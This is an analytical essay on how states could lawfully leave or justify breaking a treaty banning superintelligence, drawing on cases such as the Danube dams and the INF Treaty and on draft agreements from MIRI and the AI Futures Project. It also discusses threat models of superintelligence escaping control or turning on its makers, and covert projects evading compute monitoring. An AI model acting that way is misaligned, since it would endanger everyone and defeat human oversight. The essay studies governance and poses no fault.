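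If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party can leave only if the others agree, if the parties meant to allow it, or if the nature of the treaty implies such a right. In the last two cases it must give at least twelve months' notice.

### The dams on the Danube

The International Court of Justice considered most of the other grounds in a dispute about dams, summarised in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997). Hungary had abandoned a treaty project because it feared an environmental disaster.

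In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams on the Danube for electricity, shipping and flood control. The main power station, at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia, would release water in surges when demand for electricity was high, and a second dam downstream at Nagymaros, in Hungary, would even out the river's level. Hungary stopped work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned it that October, fearing that the system would ruin the wetlands and the riverbank wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had found the risk unacceptable, while admitting that nobody could be certain the harm would occur.

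By then the works at Gabčíkovo were mostly complete. In November 1991 Czechoslovakia began building a substitute, called Variant C, entirely on its own territory. On 19 May 1992 Hungary announced that the treaty would end six days later. In October Czechoslovakia dammed the river and diverted 80 to 90 per cent of its water. Slovakia inherited the project when Czechoslovakia split up, and it agreed with Hungary to let the Court decide.

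The International Court of Justice rejected every excuse either side offered for its breach. It ruled that Hungary had been wrong to abandon its part of the works, that Czechoslovakia had been wrong to divert the river, and that the treaty was still in force.

### When another party has broken the treaty

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets a state suspend a treaty, and in some cases end it, after another party commits a "material breach", which means repudiating the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured party may end or suspend it. If it has more, a party specially affected by the breach may normally suspend the treaty only between itself and the offender.

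An exception applies to treaties in which one party's breach "radically changes the position of every party". Any other party may then suspend its own obligations towards everyone. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example, and a ban on superintelligence would fit well, since a single successful project could endanger every country. If China built superintelligence in breach of the ban, every other party, including the United States, could lawfully suspend its own obligations. One proven breach might therefore release a dozen countries at once.

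The United States combined this ground with withdrawal when it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty, signed in 1987, banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing one. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. In February 2019 it suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice under the withdrawal clause. Russia also suspended the treaty, which ended in August. About two weeks later the United States tested a missile with a range the treaty had banned. American officials had also complained that China had many such missiles, which could be a reason to withdraw but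 could not be a breach, because China was not a party.

A safety claim adds little to this ground, because the rival must already have broken the ban. How careful its engineers are makes no difference, and a prediction that it will break the ban is not enough. Hungary lost on this point because it declared the treaty terminated while Variant C was still under construction. The Court held that Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the river, and that the earlier building work was preparation it could still have abandoned.

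By the same reasoning, a new Chinese data centre would not release the United States from a treaty that banned only the training of a superintelligence. By the time China broke the treaty, it might be too late to respond. A treaty that also banned preparations for that training would give the other parties grounds to act earlier, but it would also give them a larger number of minor violations to cite as excuses.

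A state that relies on Article 60 must notify the other parties of its claim and its reasons, then wait three months for objections, except in "cases of special urgency". The Convention lets a state make its claim late, in answer to an accusation that it has broken the treaty. A government with a secret project could therefore wait until someone discovered it and then cite the rival's earlier breach. But a state loses the right to cite a breach if, after learning of it, the state agrees, or acts as though it agrees, that the treaty remains in force. If American leaders knew about a Chinese project and kept publicly affirming the ban while secretly building their own, they might well lose their best legal argument.

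### When circumstances have changed

Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty if circumstances have changed in a way that the parties did not foresee. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis for the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do under the treaty. A state cannot use this ground if its own breach caused the change.

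Hungary cited the fall of communism, the project's declining profitability and advances in environmental science. The judges thought that none of these transformed Hungary's obligations. They also doubted that the new environmental knowledge was completely unforeseen, and noted that the treaty had articles meant to accommodate such changes.

The AI development most likely to undermine a ban would be an algorithm that let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, out of inspectors' sight. The change would be drastic, but researchers have predicted it for years, so a government could hardly call it unforeseen. The argument would be even weaker if the treaty had a procedure for updating its technical limits. A government might have a stronger case if researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence, since fear of losing control would have been a main reason for the ban.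 But the parties would probably have considered that possibility when they signed, and a state that relied on it would no longer be arguing that its rival was unsafe.

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take in response to another state's wrongdoing, to make it stop or repair the harm. The International Law Commission sets strict limits:

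- The other state must really have broken its obligations. A state that acts on a mistaken accusation is itself responsible for a breach.
- The measure must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.
- It must not involve force.
- The injured state must first call on the other to comply. It must also announce the measure and offer to negotiate, although it can skip this second step if it has to act urgently to preserve its rights.

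Slovakia argued that Variant C was a countermeasure against Hungary's breach. Hungary had acted wrongfully, and Czechoslovakia had repeatedly asked it to resume work, but the judges found that taking most of a shared river was disproportionate.

Building superintelligence would be an even worse fit as a countermeasure. A countermeasure excuses a breach only towards the offending state, so an American project aimed at China would still wrong every other party to the ban. A finished superintelligence would also be hard to reverse, particularly if it had escaped control. A secret project could not pressure China to comply, because China would not know about it. Cutting off chip sales that a trade agreement guaranteed would be a much more plausible countermeasure.

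### Self-defence

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Self-defence can excuse a state for breaching other obligations as well as for using force, but only in connection with such an attack. Training an AI model is not an armed attack, however dangerous the model might become.

Some governments also claim a right to act before an imminent attack. They often cite the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed a ship supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A research programme that takes years leaves time for deliberation. Israel said it had bombed the Iraqi reactor in 1981 in self-defence,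 but the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

In their 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court's judges could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. An advocate of racing could find some support here, arguing that if the law might permit even that, it would be odd to forbid a country to build an AI that would save it. However, the judges were considering a state already entitled to defend itself. The Commission also notes that self-defence does not excuse breaking a rule that states intended as a total restraint, binding even in war. A ban based on fear of losing control would probably be such a rule, because a runaway superintelligence would be just as dangerous in wartime.

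Secrecy would count against this plea too, because a state must report acts of self-defence to the Security Council immediately. When the Court ruled in 1986 on Nicaragua's case against the United States, it treated the American failure to report as a sign that the United States might not have believed its own claim of self-defence.

### Necessity

Necessity is the ground closest to the defensive argument because it does not require anyone to have done wrong. A state could plead it in response to a natural disaster, for example. It could therefore apply even if the rival had never signed the ban, or if the feared catastrophe was an accident.

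Under Article 25 of the 2001 articles, a state may plead necessity only if its act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and did not seriously harm an essential interest of the international community or of the states to which the obligation was owed. It may not plead necessity if the obligation rules this out or if the state contributed to the situation. The state is not the sole judge of whether these conditions are met.

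In August 1914 Germany invaded Belgium, whose neutrality it had a treaty duty to respect. It told the Belgians that French troops were about to march through their country, although France had promised to respect Belgian neutrality if its enemies did. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg admitted to the German parliament that the invasion was against international law, but said that "necessity knows no law" and that France could wait while Germany could not. The Commission calls this "perhaps the classic case" of abuse of the necessity plea. Germany's justification has the same structure as the defensive argument, which holds that a rival is about to do the forbidden thing, so we must do it first.

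In 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground in international waters off Cornwall. After other attempts to contain the oil failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn what was left. No government protested. Everyone could see the oil, Britain had already tried other methods, and the bombing did little harm to anyone.

#### A grave and imminent peril

Few people would deny that superintelligence could threaten an essential interest. The Court readily accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest. The Commission's articles also cover interests of the international community as a whole, so a government could claim to be acting for everyone.

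Showing that the peril is real and imminent is much harder. Hungary had repeatedly told Czechoslovakia that it was unsure about the dams and wanted more studies. The judges held that uncertainty, however serious, could not by itself establish a peril, and that "the mere apprehension of a possible 'peril'" was not enough. Much of the feared damage would have come from slow natural processes, and the two countries had not yet settled how to run the power station. But the judges allowed that a distant peril might count as imminent if it was already "certain and inevitable".

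This standard is hard for the defensive argument to meet. A government would first need good evidence that the rival's project existed, which the public record on China does not provide. It would then have to show that the project was likely to end in disaster, although experts disagree about this even for the American companies they know best. Even if it proved that the project had a 30 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, which most people would think more than enough reason to act, the catastrophe would be neither certain nor inevitable.

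A good lawyer would reply that the 30 per cent risk is itself the peril, and that it is certain to arise if nobody stops the project. The Commission's commentary gives this some support, stating that uncertainty about the future does not necessarily rule out the plea if the evidence reasonably available clearly establishes the peril. No court has considered a risk of this size, but I would not expect judges to insist on certainty if the evidence of the project itself was strong.

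#### The only way

A state cannot plead necessity if it had another lawful option, even a more expensive or less convenient one. The judges suggested that Hungary could have dumped gravel into the river to stop its bed from eroding, or purified river water for Budapest. Hungary was also still negotiating with Czechoslovakia. The Commission adds that those options include cooperating with other states and through international organisations.

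A government that feared a rival's superintelligence could ask for inspections, go to the Security Council, impose sanctions or restrict chip exports. If the treaty has a withdrawal clause, the government could also lawfully leave and then build superintelligence itself, so breaking the treaty is hardly ever the only way to respond.

The state could argue that three months' notice is too long when its rival is a few weeks from finishing. But the state could finish first only if its own project were nearly done too. Unless the treaty allowed a project to get that far, the state must have been breaking it for some time, probably since before the peril was imminent.

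The breach must also protect the interest at stake. A government would struggle to show that building superintelligence would avert the peril, let alone that it was the only way to do so, if it had no plan for stopping the rival from building its own later, or if its plan required an illegal attack.

#### No serious harm to others

The interest a state is protecting must outweigh the interests it harms, on a reasonable assessment and not just in the state's own opinion. This condition is a problem for a country that wants to build a machine that might endanger everyone. If the United States built one, Brazil and Indonesia would share the risk without any say in how carefully the Americans ran the project.

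The advocate would answer that other countries are better off if racing lowers the total risk. As the earlier illustration showed, whether it does depends on how likely China is to build superintelligence after an American halt, and on whether the United States could stop China if it won the race. A court applying this condition would therefore have to make the same uncertain estimates as a government deciding whether to race.

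A state might deny that the condition is binding. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, a Texas Law Review essay on necessity in cyber conflicts, finds little state practice behind it. In older disputes such as the *Caroline* affair, neither side weighed the other's interests against its own. The Court listed the condition as customary law in 1997 without citing any state practice. The essay warns that this uncertainty makes it easier for states to act in the name of necessity without properly considering the consequences for others.

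#### No contribution to the peril

In 1983 Hungary had asked to slow the project down. In February 1989 it signed an agreement to speed it up, then stopped work three months later. The judges held that even if a state of necessity had existed, Hungary had helped bring it about and so could not rely on it.

According to the Commission, a state's contribution to the danger must be substantial to defeat its plea of necessity. Ordinary commercial competition in AI might not be enough. A covert project that led the rival to start its own would be enough. Years of official statements that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world would probably be enough too. If each side had alarmed the other in such ways, neither could plead necessity, even if both were by then in real danger.

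#### A treaty made for the same emergency

A treaty can exclude the plea of necessity without mentioning it. The Commission's example is rules intended for abnormal situations of peril, when states' essential interests are clearly at stake. The ICRC, the Red Cross organisation that promotes the laws of war, says that because those laws already apply to emergencies, states can invoke necessity only where the laws expressly allow it.

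A ban on superintelligence would be meant to stop countries from building it when they most feared each other, so it would fail at its purpose if fear of a rival's project excused a breach. This seems to me the strongest legal objection to the plea, because it would hold even if the government had excellent evidence and had tried everything else. The advocate's best answer is that the parties banned superintelligence to keep everyone safe, and surely did not intend the ban to leave them helpless against a cheat. But a withdrawal clause would suggest that they had considered this and chosen withdrawal after notice as the remedy.

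#### What a successful plea would give

A state that met every condition would still be bound by the treaty. The Court held that necessity excuses a breach only while it lasts, and that the duty to comply "revives" afterwards. The state might also owe compensation, as Hungary accepted. If the United States built superintelligence out of necessity and the Chinese project then collapsed, the United States would have to comply with the ban again. That would presumably mean shutting down the system, which it might be unwilling or unable to do.

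Necessity also cannot excuse breaking the most basic rules of international law, such as the ban on aggression. If America used its superintelligence to attack China's data centres, it would need a justification other than necessity.

Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, takes a more favourable view of the plea, calling it a "safety valve" and arguing that international law needs some flexibility to survive. He considers fears of abuse unfounded because customary law limits the plea tightly. His argument is persuasive for unforeseen emergencies like the *Torrey Canyon*, where a short breach does little harm and nobody could have written a rule in time. It is less persuasive for a secret superintelligence project, which would be a long breach that endangered everyone, in an emergency that the treaty's drafters had spent months discussing.

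### Whether any of this would matter

One objection is that no court would ever rule on such a claim. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented in some way. The United States ended its general consent in the 1980s because of the Nicaragua case, and the People's Republic of China has never given general consent. The court heard the Danube case only because both governments agreed. Under the Vienna Convention, if a state objects to another's exit and they cannot settle the matter within twelve months, either can ask for conciliation. That can take up to another year, by which time a race to superintelligence could be over, and the resulting report is not binding.

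On this view, legal arguments work mainly by persuading allies and the public at home. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Kennedy administration called its naval blockade a "quarantine" and obtained the backing of the Organization of American States (OAS) instead of claiming self-defence under Article 51. No judge considered whether the blockade was legal, but the OAS vote made it easier for other governments to support the United States. In 2018 America's NATO allies publicly agreed that Russia had violated the INF Treaty, which spared Washington much of the blame for ending it. Bethmann Hollweg's plea of necessity failed badly by this measure, since the invasion of Belgium gave the British government its public reason for going to war.

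I think this view is right about the courts, but the rules still matter. An American superintelligence project would need chips from Taiwan and chip-making machines from the Netherlands, so those governments' views of its legality would matter. They would probably ask for evidence of the Chinese project, what else America had tried, and why it had not told them sooner. These questions are close to the conditions that lawyers apply. The public at home is easier to persuade, particularly if the evidence is secret, and a government's own lawyers may be easier still. The CIA's lawyers, for example, were persuaded that its model of a biological bomb was legal.

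Secrecy weakens a government's case on every legal ground for breaking or leaving a treaty. Necessity is the only ground that does not formally require notifying other states, so a secret programme could qualify in principle. In practice, a government that kept its programme secret would usually not have tried the cooperative alternatives, so it could not show that building superintelligence was the only way to avert the danger.

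| Ground | What the state must show | Main example | Public notice | Could a secret programme qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for supreme interests | Its own decision that extraordinary events threaten it | ABM Treaty, 2001–02; North Korea, 2003 | Yes, usually three to six months, with reasons | No |
| Material breach (Article 60) | Another party has already broken an essential provision | INF Treaty, 2019 | Yes, normally three months | Only by raising the breach late, if it has not accepted that the treaty continues |
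| Changed circumstances (Article 62) | An unforeseen change that transforms its obligations | Danube dams, 1997 | Yes, normally three months | Very unlikely, even if raised late |
| Countermeasures | A prior breach, and a proportionate response aimed at ending it | Variant C, 1992 | Yes, a call to comply, then notice of the measure unless urgent | No |
| Self-defence (Article 51) | An armed attack or, on a wider view, an imminent one | *Caroline*, 1837; Nicaragua, 1986 | Yes, an immediate report to the Security Council | Very unlikely, and silence counts against it |
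| Necessity (Article 25) | The only way to avert a grave and imminent peril, without serious harm to others or a substantial part in causing it | Danube dams, 1997 | No set requirement | On paper, but almost never in practice |

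## Using safety as a reason to break a ban on superintelligence

No treaty banning superintelligence is in force, but private groups have written detailed drafts. The clauses in these drafts show where a government could cite safety to justify breaking such a ban.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025 and a *Summary* in May 2026. An earlier and very similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters say that they are "not policymakers" and that their numbers are guesses. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence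 from 2030 to 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

### What the drafts forbid and allow

MIRI's agreement and the book's draft both forbid countries from building superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could inspect for that ability directly, so they limit computing power and research. Training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal. Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anything smaller would be unrestricted. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the upper limit allows.

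To enforce the ban, inspectors would track AI chips from the factory onwards. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Inspectors could also interview researchers and demand access to suspicious sites, which the book's draft would require within 24 hours.

The limits on research are needed because algorithms keep improving. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the reporting threshold.

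*Plan A* is less of a ban. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the scenario, explains that the two countries would locate an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing chips and move them to data centres that each side can audit. They would then let AI improve up to a shared ceiling, which they would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause once AI matched the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

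| | MIRI's agreement | The book's draft | *Plan A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Superintelligence, large training runs, and research leading towards it | The same | AI above the shared ceiling |
| Who decides | A council, at first only America and China, by consensus | A council of 15 countries, mostly by majority | The governments, by bargaining |
| Safety research | Approved projects using methods from an agreed list | Exceptions by two-thirds vote, even above the training limit | Encouraged, with methods made public |
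| Leaving | 12 months' notice, and loss of the ability to build | The same | The end of the deal triggers destruction of new data centres |
| Force | Narrow cyber or military attacks if other methods fail | The same | Each side can disable or destroy the other's new data centres |

Under MIRI's agreement and the book's draft, unlike under the Biological Weapons Convention, the legality of a large training run does not depend on its purpose. Anyone who exceeds the limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so a government could not escape the rule by saying it only wanted to study the danger.

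The limits on research leave more room for argument, because work on safety can also make AI more capable. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. Officials would have to decide case by case which projects to ban, and a government whose project was banned could say that the ban was preventing it from protecting people.

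The exit rules are unusually strict. Article XV of the book's draft lets a country leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. But during the 12 months' notice, the country must give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment so that inspectors can certify that it is unable to build dangerous AI. Lawful withdrawal would therefore be useless to a government that wanted to build superintelligence before a rival did, and a frightened government might be tempted to cheat in secret instead.

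Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends requiring only four months' notice for withdrawal. The fastest anyone has built a leading AI data centre is about four months, and Finke reasons that the parties need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that has just acquired enough chips. Finke also thinks countries are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little independence. A shorter notice period would make open withdrawal more attractive than secret cheating, but a race could then begin four months after any government became worried enough to give notice.

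### Permission to attack

*Article XII* of the book's draft treaty would let a country attack another's AI project before the project had harmed anyone. The attacker would need "credible evidence" that a state was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits, or imminently intended to. This would apply even to states that had never joined the treaty. Except in emergencies, the attacker would first have to try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could then sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. MIRI's agreement has a similar article.

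The article also uses safety to justify an act that would normally be forbidden, on the grounds that it prevents a greater danger from someone else. It relies on a reading of the right to self-defence that is much broader than the UN Charter's reference to an armed attack. Unlike the defensive argument, it would let a frightened government destroy a rival's superintelligence project but not build its own. A government that built superintelligence anyway would find it harder to argue afterwards that this had been the only way to avert the danger.

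A mistaken attack could still start a war. The book's draft does not define "credible evidence", and the council would review an attack only after the attacker had judged the evidence and acted. The parties would promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation, but a nuclear-armed country whose data centres had been bombed might not keep that promise. The council in MIRI's agreement might be unable to condemn an attack by America or China, because it acts by consensus and both have seats. For the same reason, either country might be able to block an inspection of itself, although each could still use its own satellites and spies.

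### From compliance to breach

Suppose a ban like MIRI's has been in force for several years, and then America breaks it. China could break it in the same way.

American analysts notice that a Chinese factory is using more electricity than its declared business needs, and that several well-known AI researchers have stopped publishing. Both facts could have innocent explanations. China only partly answers the Americans' questions, because the factory also does secret military work. The analysts know that they would be blamed for missing a covert project, so they report that they cannot rule one out.

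The president then approves a small programme to find out what a covert project could achieve. The staff sincerely believe it is defensive, because nobody can prepare for a system without understanding it. The treaty allows approved safety research, but asking for approval would tell China what American intelligence suspects. The programme's lawyers decide that it falls outside the restricted categories, much as the CIA's lawyers approved the agency's model of a biological bomb. If the programme's lawyers are wrong, America's first breach of the treaty is a failure to ask permission, which may seem minor to everyone involved.

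The team can learn little from small models about what a large one could do, so it asks to train a model above the limit. The purpose has shifted from understanding the danger to preparing for it. Supporters argue that the limit made sense only if both sides kept to it, that American engineers are more careful, and that the work can stop once China is known to be complying. The condition for stopping is very hard to meet, because no inspection can prove that China has no hidden project.

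Eventually a member of staff tells the inspectors about the American project. The American government makes its safety claim in public for the first time, but says it cannot publish the evidence without exposing its sources. Chinese leaders now have better evidence of an American breach than America ever had of a Chinese one. This gives them a new reason to start a project if they had been complying, and lets them describe any small programme they already had as a response. Each government's explanation confirms the other's fears, and outsiders may never learn which country cheated first.

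The other countries must then try to enforce the ban or let it collapse. Under the book's draft, the council could demand closer monitoring, require America to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. These measures might save the treaty if both governments wanted to return to it. MIRI has also considered what happens when a country tries to build superintelligence quickly. It expects other countries to sabotage the project, but accepts that those with their own chips may join the race if they are not certain they can stop it. Few countries could be certain of stopping America or China.

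The best time to prevent the breach was at the beginning, when an inspection of the Chinese factory might have shown whether the Chinese project existed. Once the president had approved a secret programme, the officials responsible for it had a reason to keep believing that the project was real.

### When the alarm is false

How much weight a suspicion of cheating deserves depends on how often intelligence agencies wrongly suspect countries that are complying. Suppose that 10 per cent of rivals cheat on a ban, and that agencies flag 80 per cent of the cheats and 20 per cent of the compliers. Out of 100 rivals, they would flag 8 of the 10 cheats and 18 of the 90 compliers. Only 8 of the 26 flagged rivals, or about 31 per cent, would be cheating.

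If an intelligence agency wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of the rivals that complied, the share of flagged rivals that were actually cheating would rise to about 82 per cent. Catching more cheats would help much less. If the agency caught all of them but still wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the compliers, only 36 per cent of flagged rivals would be cheating.

The answer also depends on how common cheating was to begin with:

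| Share of rivals that cheat | Chance that a flagged rival is cheating, with 20% false alarms | The same, with 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 29% |
| 10% | 31% | 82% |
| 50% | 80% | 98% |

An official who assumes that half of all rivals cheat will find an unreliable warning of cheating persuasive, while a colleague who thinks cheating is rare will not. They could agree about how reliable the warning is and still disagree about whether to break the treaty.

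A second check helps if it is not prone to the same mistakes as the first. Suppose that inspectors visit the flagged rival, and that their error rates match those of the first check but their evidence is independent. If they also find signs of cheating, the chance that the rival is cheating rises from 31 to 64 per cent. If they find nothing, it falls back to 10 per cent. A second agency studying the same satellite photograph as the first would add much less.

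Even a low rate of false alarms becomes a problem over time. Suppose two countries both comply with the ban for ten years, and each has a 2 per cent chance every year of wrongly flagging the other for a violation. The chance of at least one false alarm over the decade is about one in three. If the yearly chance is 20 per cent, a false alarm is almost certain.

A government might weigh such a warning using some earlier figures. If America's project had a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and an unhurried Chinese one had 30 per cent, racing lowered the total risk only if China was more than 75 per cent likely to build superintelligence. A 31 per cent suspicion of a covert project would be far too low. An 82 per cent suspicion would be just enough if every covert project succeeded, but if half of them failed, the chance of a Chinese superintelligence would be only 41 per cent. The 75 per cent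 threshold also depends on America being able to stop China after winning the race, and leaves out inspection and sabotage as alternatives.

If a government attacked every flagged rival in the first example, about 69 per cent of its attacks would hit a country that had kept the treaty. That error rate counts against bombing a data centre too, even though bombing one is less dangerous than building a superintelligence and might seem justified on weaker evidence.

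### Whether fear of AI would prevent cheating

Supporters of a ban hope governments will comply because superintelligence would endanger its owner too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, makes this case in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He says a country's own nuclear weapons are very unlikely to explode on it by accident, but he thinks AI would more likely than not turn on its makers under current conditions. He adds that superintelligence could let a president become a dictator, which gives Americans another reason to want a deal. In a trust dilemma, leaders who believed this would not want to cheat as long as they expected the other side to comply.

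In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argues that a government that fears a rival's secret project may be tempted to build superintelligence first so as not to be crushed. MIRI acknowledges in its own agreement that leaders may one day weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of "nullifying the agreement and building ASI themselves". A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a harder case, in which both governments have found a way to run superintelligence on hidden computers. Each would then have to fear superintelligence enough to refuse to run it, even knowing that the other could do so undetected. This requires more conviction than agreeing to a ban that inspectors can check.

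Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what leaders fear. A leader who thinks nobody can control superintelligence has little reason to build one, even if the rival is cheating, because a second project would add to the danger. Exposing or sabotaging the rival's project would be better. But a leader who thinks only the rival would lose control has the strongest safety reason to break the ban. Tan's "saviour premium" described the same temptation. A leader who mainly fears domination may also cheat, but would care less about how safe either project was.

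Frank assessments of a country's own AI laboratories could help keep a ban in place. For example, METR's doubts about Anthropic's safety evidence make it harder for an American president to assume that an American superintelligence would be safe. But a future president might dismiss the danger, as Trump did in 2026.

### Designs meant to remove the excuse

Several features of the proposed agreements would weaken a safety claim by dealing with the fears behind it.

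#### Shared monitoring

In *Plan A*, each country's auditors would work in the other's data centres and check the monitoring equipment. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres, and that monitoring might add only 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact, like the Allied staffs of the Second World War. They could probably resolve many false alarms by telephone. The wartime allies cooperated even though they did not trust each other completely, as Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project showed.

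The remaining worry is the small share of chips that nobody can find. According to Astral Codex Ten, the *Plan A* team estimates that a project using the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* says the team tested its plan against a secret Chinese programme under a hydroelectric dam and found that the programme would probably fail. If the estimate is right, suspicion of such a project would be a reason to search harder rather than to start building, because there would still be time. The estimate assumes that algorithms improve slowly, since better ones would let a hidden project do more with the chips it has.

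#### Joint research

*Plan A* would also make AI research public, but not the finished models, because a covert project could copy them. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the aim as letting each country take the time it needs without worrying that the other will cut corners. This would answer the claim that a rival's system is less safe, because American engineers could see which precautions China was taking and share better ones.

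*Plan A* would not reassure an official who fears Chinese domination. Davidson points out that under the deal China would nearly catch up in computing power and would have all the algorithms, so it would be much better placed to win if the deal collapsed. He still thinks *Plan A* would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of Chinese dominance.

#### Reversible computing power

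A pause could make a later race more dangerous, because countries would have had years to build more chips. Davidson calculates that in *Plan A* total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. *Plan A* estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would once have taken a year might take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. A government that suspected cheating would have almost no time to check before deciding whether to cheat too.

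*Plan A* would use "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction" to stop either side from using the pause to prepare for a faster race, as *A short summary of AI 2040* explains. America would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also need regular coded messages from the other side to keep running. If the deal collapsed, both countries would lose the computing power they had gained under it.

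Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat. If America broke the ban, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or keep its own and join the race. To stop America rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, and America would do the same to China. By then, chip factories and robots could make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would be hard to reconcile with the agreement Bessent reported in November 2026 to keep humans involved in military decisions.

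*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a missile launch, but a dangerous advance in AI might be visible only to experts who disagree about it. A country that depended less on AI than its rival could therefore destroy everyone's computers for its own advantage and say that it was acting for safety.

Davidson leans towards limiting new chips and factories while letting software improve slowly. This would leave less computing power available for a sudden race. Governments could add more later, but they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built. Davidson thinks the main disadvantage is that making AI more capable with extra chips is probably safer than doing so with new software, partly because large models can reason in text that people can read. Software advances are also more likely to leak to covert projects. MIRI's approach would limit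 both chips and software research but leave existing chips in place for permitted uses. MIRI acknowledges that this would shorten the warning time if a country broke out of the ban. Without the chips and their supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build superintelligence, but the world would also lose many useful AI services.

#### Agreed conditions for resuming

A government might also justify breaking a ban by claiming that superintelligence was now safe to build, or that other countries were refusing to lift the ban for selfish reasons. Clear conditions for resuming development would make these claims harder to use. MIRI suggests several conditions, including a record of solving alignment problems over many years, a consensus among experts that the methods would work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse.

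Finke found that none of the treaties in his survey specified what would end the whole agreement. He proposes a fixed period for the ban and a new organisation, created at the start, to decide what would make development safe. Governments would then not have to agree in advance on scientific questions that nobody can yet answer. But governments might reject the organisation's conclusions, and a known end date would encourage companies to prepare for a race. The end date could therefore create new suspicion, because preparing to resume development lawfully might look much like preparing to cheat.

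*Plan A* has no detailed procedure for deciding what is unsafe. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns while in use. American regulators consider this dangerous but Chinese regulators do not, so the two leaders bargain and threaten each other until they agree to ban it. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments would be unlikely to make their economies so vulnerable to a rival without better rules for settling such disputes. Kokotajlo replied that his team had considered more structure and would welcome a better proposal, but that public research and the threat of destruction would still improve on the present situation. The objection is serious for a treaty meant to stop governments from citing safety as a reason to break it, because neither government would have an agreed way to show that the other's claim was wrong.

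### How likely these agreements are to succeed

Advocates of these proposals do not expect governments to adopt them soon. MIRI wrote in 2025 that the political will for its agreement did not yet exist. It proposes moving gradually, starting with limited promises, shared information and secure channels between officials. The incident channel that America and China announced in September 2026 is far short of a ban, but it resembles one of those early steps.

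Rodriguez and Cox report that *Plan A*'s authors give a 5 to 20 per cent chance of governments adopting it or something like it. Even if they do, Kokotajlo puts the chance of a total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent. He compares this to Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks the alternatives are worse. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites individual estimates by *Plan A*'s authors of 3 to 15 per cent for the scenario, and their estimate of a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years.

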